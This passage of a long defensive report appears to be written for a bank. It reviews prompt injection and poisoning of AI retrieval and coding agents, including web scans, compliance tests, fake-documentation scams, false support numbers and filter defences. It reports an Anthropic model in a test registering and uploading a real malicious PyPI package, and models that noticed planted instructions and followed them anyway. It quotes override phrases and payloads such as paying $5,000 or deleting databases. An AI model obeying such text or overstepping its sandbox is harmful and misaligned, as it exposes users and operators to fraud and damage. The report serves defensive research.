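
where N is now the number of tasks that could have led an agent to one of the faulty lines, r is the chance that it read the line, f the chance that it tried to follow it, and e the chance that the package installed and could reach the researchers' server. The experiment supplies the left-hand side, a few dozen. It supplies none of the four factors on the right.

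For example, 40 installs would mean that 80% of agents obeyed the faulty lines if 50 agents read them, 1% if 4,000 did, and 0.01% if 400,000 did. The reported results fit all three rates, which would support very different conclusions about how careful coding agents are. The researchers would also have missed any agents that installed a package in an environment with no internet connection.

Only the vendors' server logs would show how often agents requested the files, but studies of such requests suggest that the number is small. Common Crawl reports that Ahrefs found 97% of the llms.txt files in its survey were never requested, leaving roughly 1,150 that were requested at least once. Semrush, another marketing-software company, searched two months of one site's logs for four names linked to AI companies, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Google-Extended, and found none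 of them.

If the faulty files were equally neglected, then the few agents that did read them must have obeyed quite often. But neither study fits the case well. The files belonged to some of the largest companies in the world, whose documentation gets far more visitors than a typical site's. Semrush looked for the crawlers that AI companies use to gather pages in bulk, while a coding agent on a programmer's machine may fetch a file with an ordinary download command that carries none of those names. (Google-Extended would not have appeared in any log, because it is a label that site owners use in robots.txt and not a separate crawler.)

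More software may also be reading llms.txt files. specification.website's */llms.txt* explains that the 2026 revision of the convention lets a site announce the file through a link, so software no longer has to guess its address.

### Whether the agents got the names from the files

A response to the researchers' server proves that some machine ran the package, but not that an agent read about it in an llms.txt file, because a new package can get installed in at least three other ways.

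Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how an Anthropic model, working in what was supposed to be a closed test, found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model created an email address, registered an account on the real PyPI registry and uploaded a malicious package under the missing name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it. At least one was an automated scanner belonging to a security company that routinely installs and analyses PyPI packages.

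The document that named the package was inside the test environment, so these outside systems presumably found the package through the registry. As a rough baseline, then, one new package that no public document recommends can reach 15 machines in an hour. The Pandex total of a few dozen is not much larger. The response after four minutes is also what one would expect from a scanner that watches for new uploads. The process records are much stronger evidence, because a scanner's process chain wouldn't normally include Claude or Codex. The number of responses with a coding agent in the chain therefore matters more than the total, but the published accounts don't give that number.

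The agent may also have found the name somewhere else. A vendor that gets a package name wrong in its llms.txt has often made the same mistake in its manual, README file or a tutorial, and an llms-full.txt file is by design a copy of other pages. This makes little difference to the bank, since the agent would still have followed faulty documentation, but it weakens the conclusion that llms.txt is especially dangerous, because removing the file would leave the same command on the page it came from.

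Alternatively, the model may have made up the name by itself. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an earlier experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who asked several language models 2,500 programming questions and noted which non-existent packages they recommended repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`, a wrong name for a real tool. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times within three months. Some of those downloads surely came from scanners and registry mirrors, and people could have guessed such an obvious name as easily as a model could.

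The last two explanations can overlap, which makes them hard to separate. If a vendor used a language model to write its llms.txt, and the model invented a package name, a coding agent built on a similar model might produce the same name without opening the file. The chatbot placeholders that Common Crawl found show that models write some of these files.

The researchers could have included a control group by registering an equal number of plausible package names that appear in no documentation and comparing how many installs by coding agents each set received. They could also have published llms.txt files on their own sites, each with a different new package name, and counted the requests for each file and the installs of each package. They could then have calculated installs per request, which the original data did not allow, though the sites would probably have had few visitors. Both designs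 would have raised the same ethical problem as the original experiment, which ran code on the computers of companies that had not agreed to it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by serving only errors from their lapsed domains.

Even with these doubts, the result matters to an attacker, who needs only a few agents to install the package, however many others decline. Registering a package name is free, and a few dozen machines, including some at the world's largest companies, ran a stranger's code as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one name that somebody had already registered and used for real malware. The bank can learn much less from the experiment about how likely its own agents are to make this mistake. It could find out more by putting a harmless unregistered name into a copy of its vendor's documentation and counting how often its agents try to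 install it.

### False pages in AI search

Search assistants answer questions and usually don't install anything, so a field test has to measure whether they repeat a false claim. SPLX's cloaking test shows that a live product will accept text that no human visitor sees. It does not show how often ordinary users would encounter such a page, which depends on what else exists on the subject.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, correct documents crowded out planted ones. A claim about an invented person or product has no correct documents to compete with, so a test that uses one measures the attacker's best case. Researchers could measure how much protection legitimate text gives in a real search engine by publishing false pages on both invented products and well-covered subjects such as refunds, and asking the same questions before and after publication.

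## Web scans and incident reports

Site owners already publish a lot of text aimed at AI systems, so researchers can study it without planting their own. A web scan shows that the text exists, but not whether an AI system ever retrieved it or whether it harmed anyone. To learn that, researchers need other evidence, mostly chatbot tests and reports from people who lost money.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

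The most detailed scan so far is by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The phrases came from earlier research and published attacks, with variations in the wording. The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet addresses, which lets them find servers that no page links to.

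The search returned 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles that quote an attack to explain it, so the researchers had to work out which matches were addressed to a model. They confirmed 15,387. They often labelled similar matches as a group, and they accepted every match in an HTTP header without further inspection. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and browsers don't display them. Accepting these matches is sensible because "ignore all previous instructions" has no normal use in a header. But 7,887 of the confirmed instances are in headers, so the researchers accepted more than half of the total this way.

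Only the Common Crawl results indicate how common the practice is, because the team asked the other two engines for the phrases directly. In Common Crawl they confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

$$\frac{285}{24{,}834{,}442} \approx 0.0011\% \qquad \frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0008\%$$

That is about one host in 87,000 and one page in 124,000. The bank can't use the page figure, because its crawler returns to the same few sites every night, and a few hosts repeat the same instruction on hundreds of pages while nearly all others have none. The host figure is closer to the chance that the payment vendor's site contains such text. The true chance may be lower, since Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains.

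The wording is very repetitive. The team sorted the instances into 363 templates, and just 54 templates cover 95% of the instances. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the combined collection. It almost always appears once per host, which looks more like one server set-up copied across many machines than many independent decisions.

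Site operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl instances. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, and 2% came from users writing comments. Outsiders may rarely alter other people's pages, or they may avoid the phrases that the scan looked for.

### What the instructions ask for

An instance can have several aims, so the counts in this table overlap.

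| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

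Khodayari and colleagues class the second and third aims as defensive. A job advertisement might tell AI systems to begin their application with "I AM A BOT", which lets the employer filter out automated applicants. But defence is hard to distinguish from attack. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers, which the researchers class as offensive. In one of their examples, this request appears next to a notice about training AI on the site's content, so whoever wrote it was probably trying to spoil a scraper's data.

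Openly dangerous requests are rare. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted secrets such as access keys. Another 157 instances contained commands, for example to delete a database. An agent with the right permissions could do serious damage by obeying them, but most read like jokes.

Of the instances here, the promotional ones most resemble a vendor slanting its own manual. One host has 540 pages with instructions for AI systems to treat each page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other. If an operator indexed that site alongside its competitors' pages, a model that followed these instructions would favour the site for no good reason, and the answer would look normal.

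### How much of it survives extraction

About 51% of the 15,387 instances are in headers and 30% are in ordinary page elements such as paragraphs. Another 13% are in structured data, the machine-readable blocks that sites include for search engines, 4% are in comments in the page's code, and 1% are in page metadata. Software that keeps only the text of a page's ordinary elements would therefore discard about 70% of the instances, and s in the bank's formula is zero for those.

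The other 30% usually get through, even when a person can't see them. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test in which Saxton put six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections, then asked his own AI system about the bins. Extraction removed the instructions in an HTML comment and an image description. It kept the other four: white text on a white background, text in a block marked as not to be displayed, text in an element one pixel wide, and a visible note to AI assistants. The extractor reads the text in the page's code without applying its styling, so the model received all four in the same form as the rest of the page's text. The test covered one page and one person's set-up, but many extractors work this way.

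In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues checked the 4,608 instances in page elements and classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible. Most of the rest had disappeared. Their broad definition of "hidden" includes text whose contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, though many people can read text somewhat below it. It also includes text outside the visible part of the window, which a reader may be able to reach by scrolling.

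HTTP headers reach a model only if the fetching tool passes them on, as some coding agents' tools do. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, and found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to an llms.txt file or an MCP server. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them pranks. A scan of llms.txt files by the company behind this study found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites.

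The instructions also tend to last. Khodayari and colleagues checked the affected pages in the Internet Archive and found that 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. This overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because the sample includes only pages where the text was still present in October 2025. But 34% of the instances in page elements were gone by the following January.

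### Three company reports from spring 2026

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. They found much the same mixture of pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude. Google attributes most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes.

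When Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also holds different pages each month, so a small change may reflect which pages the crawler happened to visit.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live sites, including one with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani argues that shared wording across several sites suggests organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

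Copying seems the more likely explanation for the shared wording. A request to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears both in Khodayari and colleagues' examples and on a blog post that another company found, and people could have copied that joke without coordinating. Sewani presents a hidden instruction to send users to a particular website as one of the most widely deployed patterns, but in Khodayari and colleagues' data, a template with nearly the same wording appears on 359 pages, all on one host.

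*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives stronger evidence of malice. One page, an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount, contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. The page's creator hid the text in many ways, including encoding it and having the browser assemble it after the page loaded. The creator clearly put effort into this and expected to make money from it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advertisement checker.

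Unit 42 found that the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. These shares come from the company's own monitoring, which is not a random sample of the web, so they don't contradict Google's account. Adding the companies' cases together would count at least one twice, because the page asking for $5,000 appears in both Sewani's list and Unit 42's.

### What a search for phrases cannot find

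A list of phrases finds only the attacks that use them. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because the search misses new wording, disguised text, most other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login. If the phrases catch a share c of the pages that contain instructions to AI systems, then

$$\text{true number of pages} = \frac{\text{number found}}{c}$$

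Nobody has measured c. The count would rise from 9,676 pages to about 19,000 (one page in 62,000) if c were 0.5, and to nearly a million (one in 1,240) if c were 0.01.

Cloaking makes the problem worse, since Common Crawl may receive only the clean page. In Andrews' scan, 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Those sites could already serve the crawler a different page, though they weren't necessarily doing so.

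A bigger problem for the bank is that the method misses nearly all false statements and ordinary-looking installation steps. Neither a sentence saying that refunds take sixty days nor `pip install examplepay examplepay-verify` contains a suspicious phrase, so c is close to zero for such content, and even a perfect scan of the whole web for injection phrases would leave the number of cases unknown. Finding them requires checking the content against the facts, for example by checking whether each package exists, as Hertz's team did with llms.txt files.

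The choice of search phrases also affects what the scans find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instances try to override the model's task directly rather than persuade it subtly, but searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" made that result almost inevitable. Google's finding of low sophistication has the same weakness, because a knowledgeable attacker would avoid the best-known phrases. The figures are a lower bound on instructions aimed at AI but not on attacks, since many of the instances are protests, jokes or defences.

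### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions the researchers had found. They randomly selected 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and asked for a summary. The researchers read every answer and counted a trial as successful if the model followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

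The formats were plain text, the page's HTML code, the raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. Some answers failed altogether because the page was too long for the model, and the last column of the table excludes these failures.

| Format | Instruction followed | No usable answer | Followed, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
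| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The failures thus explain only a little of the difference between the formats, although the correction is rough because the small models, which failed most often, were also the most likely to follow the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues think that code and headers help a model by showing when an instruction is somewhere odd, such as in a comment or an invisible block. Plain text removes those clues, which is a problem for retrieval systems because most of them, including the bank's, convert pages to plain text before storing them.

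The three smallest models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, the highest rate for any group. The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in plain text, and close to none in most other formats. Across all 5,200 trials, the models complied 81 times, or 1.6%.

The plain-text rate may still underestimate f. Converting a page to plain text should remove headers and comments, so in some trials the model probably never saw the instruction. If conversion removed half of the 100 instructions, the models would have followed nearly 8% of the rest.

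The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and a small ByteDance model, flagged the injection in 25% of trials, and the smallest models flagged it in 5%. In six trials a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German. Shmueli also saw Sonnet point out the instruction involving the fake package and follow it anyway.

### Why laboratory rates are so much higher

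Kao and colleagues' agent followed instructions in altered README files in up to 85% of trials, compared with 1.6% here. Both studies gave the model the page directly, so retrieval can't explain the gap.

Much of the difference must come from the text itself. A laboratory attacker writes for one task and keeps the version that works best. The 100 instructions from the web had many authors. Probably few of them had tried their instructions on a model, and some were joking. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney also used a summarising task, but with a hidden passage written for it and a system without safeguards. The passage took over every run.

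Whether a model follows instructions on a page also depends on the user's request. Printing "cabbage" has nothing to do with summarising a page about accessibility, but installing what a guide lists is a normal part of setting up a payments library. Andrews' tests isolate this effect better than most. She gave Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, running in Claude Code, a site with instructions in its headers, and by default none of them acted on the instructions. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. The sample is very small, but the change is large, and Shmueli's agents had a similar prompt.

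The studies also use different models, though this doesn't consistently favour one side. Khodayari and colleagues' set includes several small models, which raise the average. In Shmueli's tests, changing only the model took the rate from 100% with Haiku to zero with Opus. The retrieval experiments mostly use plain passages, the format in which web instructions also worked best, so page format has the opposite effect from what one might expect.

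Many laboratory studies define a successful attack differently. Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model repeats a false answer, which none of the 5,200 trials tested. Their high success rates are therefore compatible with the low ones here.

A bank could reasonably assume that f is a few per cent or less for stray text already on the web. The laboratory figures are a better guide when someone has studied the bank's assistant and written a passage for it. The scans don't show how many such people there are.

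### Fake documentation that charges a fee

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a live attack in which a website posed as the manual of a Python library. The site, found by the security company Zscaler, told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and guided them through a payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. According to SC Media, the library's name was `requests-secure-v2`, and the page contained hidden keywords such as "Fix FatalError" to raise its search ranking. Such a page would attract agents looking up error messages.

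Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four made the payment, including versions of Llama and Gemini. The site is evidence of a real attempt, and the test is evidence of compliance in a sandbox, but neither establishes that any programmer's agent found the site and paid. The site's owner also sought money from human visitors, so may have earned something even if no agent paid.

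A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, no model rated the imitation as legitimate. Adding correct documents had a similar protective effect in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory experiments.

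### False content that live chatbots repeated

Public chatbots have also repeated claims from false or dishonest pages. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. He had invented the claim, so presumably few correct pages competed with it.

Landymore also reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy the products of about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. The results were worst for smaller brands. The test shows that the chatbots retrieve and recommend risky sites, but it included no purchases, and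 the sites' owners may have been targeting ordinary search engines.

The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers. They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly when few reliable pages cover a question, and that such citations are weak evidence of successful manipulation.

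The two studies' findings differ less than their headline figures. NewsGuard's questions included leading ones and some that asked for the false story, which pushes its rate up. It also counted a claim as repeated regardless of where the chatbot found it, and these stories circulate far beyond the network. Links to the network's own sites are better evidence that chatbots retrieve its pages. They appeared in about 12% of NewsGuard's answers (56 of 450) and 8% of those that Alyukov and colleagues collected. Neither study measured whether readers believed the answers, and the chatbots have changed a great deal since.

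### False support numbers

The best evidence of harm to ordinary people comes from fake customer-service numbers. *Израильские эксперты* (NEWSru.co.il, September 2026) reported that Israeli researchers had uncovered a campaign to plant false telephone numbers, email addresses and links in AI systems' answers. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) adds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search had sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month after the NEWSru.co.il report, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported that travellers had lost thousands of dollars after Google showed them fake numbers.

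Someone publishes a page with an airline's name and a scammer's phone number, an AI system repeats the number, and a customer calls it. The attack needs no injected instruction or coding agent. A person who asks for a support number will probably call it, so e, the chance that an answer has an effect, may be far higher than for an answer that gives the wrong refund period.

Even this evidence is incomplete. It comes from news reports, which include no figures on how often the false numbers appear. To prove that a planted page caused a particular loss, an investigator would need the answer the victim saw and the page it came from, but AI answers change from one hour to the next. Google's ordinary search results can also show a scammer's number, so a victim may not remember whether it came from those results or from the AI answer.

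A chatbot can also give a wrong contact when nobody has planted one. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026), ChatGPT sent some people with computer problems to 404 Media, a news outlet that offers no technical support. Over several months, the outlet received dozens of messages that seemed to be written with AI, and its staff reviewed a few conversations in which the chatbot had suggested the outlet. A wrong contact in an answer therefore doesn't prove poisoning unless someone finds the planted page it came from.

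The bank is exposed to this attack even if its own assistant works perfectly, because its customers also ask public chatbots how to reach it. It can't delete a scammer's page from another company's index, but it can regularly ask the main chatbots for its own phone number, save the answers with their sources, and report any false page to the chatbot's operator and the site's host. Stating the right number plainly on several of its own pages might also help crowd out a false one.

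## Tests of defences that check documents before the model reads them

An operator can check a document when the crawler collects it, when software extracts its text, or when the system retrieves it to answer a question. Most research concerns the retrieval stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four mainly about protecting the stored corpus, recording where its documents came from, or repairing it. Much of the advice on which documents to admit is therefore based on reasoning rather than measurement.

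### Deciding which documents to admit

The simplest admission check is a list of approved sources. If the bank's crawler accepts pages only from the vendor's domain, a stranger's new page about refunds never enters the index, and *a* in the bank's formula falls to zero for that route. But the list doesn't stop an attacker who steals a password from the vendor's documentation team and changes "ten business days" to "sixty". The altered page is on the approved domain, so the crawler accepts it, and *a* is as high as it would be without the list.

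Proof of domain ownership has a similar weakness, because it shows who controls a site, not whether the text is true. The attacker in the Context7 case could have passed an ownership check, since the malicious library was their own. Owners usually prove control by placing a code on the site or in the domain's records. The check is more useful if the operator repeats it before each crawl, because someone who buys a lapsed domain won't have that code.

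The table runs the main checks against four routes of attack. The entries follow from how each check works, not from experiments.

| Check | Stranger's new page | Outsider's edit to an approved wiki | Takeover of the vendor's account | Lapsed domain with a new owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-source list | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect if the domain is on the list |
| Proof of ownership | No effect if the attacker owns the site | No effect | No effect | Stops it if repeated |
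| Vendor's digital signature | Stops it | Stops it if the vendor reviews edits before signing | Stops it if the attacker lacks the signing key | Stops it |
| Pinned copy (one reviewed version) | Stops it | Stops later edits | Stops later edits | Stops later edits |
| Comparison with the last copy | Shows a new page | Shows the edit | Shows the edit | Shows the edit |
| Waiting before adoption | Little effect | Helps if readers fix the edit | Helps if the vendor notices | Little effect |

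Text that the vendor itself planted passes the list, the ownership check and the signature check. None of the six checks catches the faulty package names that Hertz's team found.

The pinned copy has been tested most directly. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building rules. Its filter used a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash of each, and ranked any passage from outside the manifest too low to reach the model. The attack targeted 72 questions with five planted documents each. The filter cut the share of answers that gave the attacker's value from 15.7% to 2.3%. Correct answers to the attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, and the system refused none of those questions. The filter didn't reduce accuracy on other questions, though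 a variant with different settings lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on an index with no planted documents.

The filter treats a genuine amendment that nobody has added to the manifest the same as a forged one, because it doesn't check whether a document is true. Yet users of building rules need new amendments most. To measure the effect on answers, He indexed a real 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depend on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it on the manifest, and 17 with it indexed but not on the manifest, even though the filter should have blocked it in that last case.

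The filter had blocked the amendment's passages, but the system also uses a graph of facts that it builds while indexing. The graph's descriptions merge text from several documents and don't record which document each part came from. Those descriptions carried the amendment's wording to the model, along with the planted values that still got through. The operator should therefore apply a manifest before indexing, because by the time a question arrives, the system may have copied a document's content into places the filter doesn't check.

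Pinning a copy would be a bigger drawback for the bank than these figures suggest, because its assistant is meant partly to report current fees. The bank could pin the installation guide, which seldom changes, and let the fee table update after someone reviews the changes. Comparing each new copy with the last gives that reviewer two lines to read instead of a whole manual. The reviewer still needs an independent way to check those lines, such as calling the vendor, because both "sixty days" and `examplepay-verify` look plausible.

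The little evidence on unaided human review is discouraging, since nobody in Kao and colleagues' user study noticed the planted instructions. A forged update may be especially convincing. In one test, which used three planted notices of invented amendments, the model repeated the false value in all 18 answers. A typical answer gave the true stair width of 800 mm, then said that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. The automatic scorer marked many of these answers correct because they contained the true figure.

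The argument for delayed adoption still depends on Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia, which has far more watchful readers than a vendor's manual. US security agencies recommend digital signatures for training data, but a bank can check a signature only if the vendor signs its documentation.

### Removing hidden text and scanning for instructions

Ordinary text extraction discards most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, but it keeps text hidden only by styling, such as Saxton's white text on a white background. An operator can remove more hidden text by rendering each page as a browser would and keeping only what is visible, but this also deletes legitimate text in collapsed sections, which many help pages use.

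*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) mentions Unicode normalisation as another measure operators can deploy. It converts variant characters to a standard form, so that a scanner recognises "ignore" even when it is written in the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting. Neither measure stops a false statement written in ordinary, visible text.

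A scanner then looks for text that seems to instruct a model. Its weakness is arithmetic. If π is the share of pages that are poisoned, t the share of poisoned pages that the scanner flags, and f the share of clean pages that it flags by mistake, then

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The following numbers are invented. The bank's crawler collects 10,000 new or changed pages a year, and one of them is poisoned, so π is 0.0001. The scanner flags 95% of poisoned pages and 1% of clean ones. Over the year it will raise about 100 false alarms and will probably flag the poisoned page. Any given alarm therefore has a 0.9% chance of being real.

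| Clean pages flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |

A scanner that caught every poisoned page would barely improve the middle row, because poisoned pages are so rare that nearly all the alarms come from clean pages. If one page in 100 were poisoned, about half of the same scanner's alarms would be real.

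A hundred false alarms a year is about two a week, which a bank can investigate. Keeping a reviewer attentive after the first fifty is harder. A large documentation service would have far more alarms than its staff could read. Scanning only changed pages also helps, because scanning a whole manual every night would repeatedly flag the same clean pages.

Measured false-alarm rates vary widely. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran several published filters on four collections of documents. A test of how natural the text is had the lowest rate, wrongly flagging 0.3% of clean passages, and a test that looks for contradictions between passages had the highest, at 42%. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a filter that caught every attack with 1.5% false alarms when the attacker did not try to evade it. It also cites another detector that missed about 96% of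 attacks tuned with knowledge of a system's internals.

These filters judge retrieved passages, so their rates are only a rough guide to scanning crawled pages. Software manuals would probably produce more false alarms because they are full of commands. Even on the general web, about half of Khodayari and colleagues' phrase matches were false alarms.

### Filtering what a question retrieves

Filters applied at retrieval only have to check the few passages returned for a question. Many look for traces of an attack in the text, but *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that the attacker controls the text and can change those traces.

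Chang and colleagues tested this with the optimised prefixes that brought their planted command into the top five results. One defence measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Here t₁ to tₙ are the text's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Clean documents in the financial corpus averaged 46.6 and planted ones 154.1, so a filter could have separated many of them. The researchers then repeated the planted text within each document. Models predict repeated text easily, so the planted documents' average fell to 14.4, which made them look more natural than the clean ones by this measure.

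Another defence rewords each question before searching, in the hope that a prefix tuned to the original wording will no longer match. In most of the 11 corpora, this reduced the share of questions that retrieved the planted text by less than ten percentage points, although in a collection about COVID-19 the share fell to around 44%. Attackers could reverse these reductions completely by tuning the prefix on several rewordings. On MS MARCO, the planted text was then retrieved for 79% of questions, compared with 70% for the original attack with no defence.

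Masking ten random tokens in each document made no difference. Masking exactly the attacker's tokens helped, but a defender doesn't know which tokens those are. The most common token in the prefixes for financial questions was "business".

Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences on the same questions. The table shows attack success rates for four of them on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini. RobustRAG generates an answer from each passage separately, then combines the results. TrustRAG removes retrieved passages that are too similar to one another and adds other checks.

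| Defence | *PoisonedRAG* | Calls the correct answer outdated | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% |

Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's performance depends on how the attack works. TrustRAG appears to be clearly the best of the defences tested, and accuracy under attack also rose from 27% to 68% in the first column. *PoisonedRAG* plants five similar passages per question, and TrustRAG detects the similarity. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published filtering code, the five planted passages took all five places for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter passed nothing to the model for 84 questions.

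A model given no documents can still answer a general-knowledge question from its training, but it can't do that for a payment vendor's refund period. A single altered sentence in the vendor's manual also has no near-copies for a duplicate filter to detect. If the vendor's unaltered pages repeat the refund terms in similar words, the filter might even remove those pages.

Kumar and Sahaym found the same problem in many of the 21 published evaluations of defences they reviewed. At least eight used planted passages that contained the exact question, five used passages with some other giveaway such as unusual length or repetition, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the filter as deployed. To see how much the copied question mattered, they deleted it from *PoisonedRAG*'s own passages and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the passages. RAGuard, a filter based on perplexity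 and similarity to the question, missed 19% of them before the change and 76% after it. An edited refund page wouldn't contain a customer's exact question, so the bank should expect a miss rate closer to 76%.

Papers on newer filters report better results. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 0.8% to 8% across three benchmarks, under a *PoisonedRAG*-style attack. *ShieldRAG* (2026) kept the success rates of three separate attacks to 2% or less on Natural Questions with a small Llama model. When the researchers mixed the attacks, the success rate rose to 5% and accuracy fell from at least 85% to 77%. A real attacker can also mix methods and study the filter first.

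Filtering out passages that copy the question can also make legitimate searches worse. Sung and colleagues rejected any document that contained nearly all of a question's words, which removed every planted copy of the full question. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ranking quality for legitimate searches fell only from 0.465 to 0.440 on the scientific corpus, but it halved on the medical one, from 0.267 to 0.134. A stricter rule also caught attackers who knew four of the question's words, but it left legitimate searches nearly useless, with ranking quality of 0.082 on the scientific corpus and 0.065 on the medical one.

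They also tried reranking for diversity, which favours documents unlike those already chosen. Planted documents reached the top ten exactly as often as before. The method takes the most relevant document first, which was probably often a planted one. Limiting how many passages may come from one site would similarly fail to stop a single altered passage, though it would stop someone from filling all five places from one site. For questions about the vendor's product, the limit would mostly remove honest pages.

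A low attack success rate can mean that the system has stopped answering. One test combined the manifest filter with a check that each answer follows from its cited passages. Attack success fell to zero, but the system refused 77% of the attacked questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 32%. Refusing may be right for a question about a fire escape, but an operator should see the refusal rate before choosing a defence.

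### Answering from passages separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence designed to limit how much any one passage can influence the answer, whatever the passage contains. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In one version, the software then extracts keywords from these answers, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and gives the model only the common ones for its final answer.

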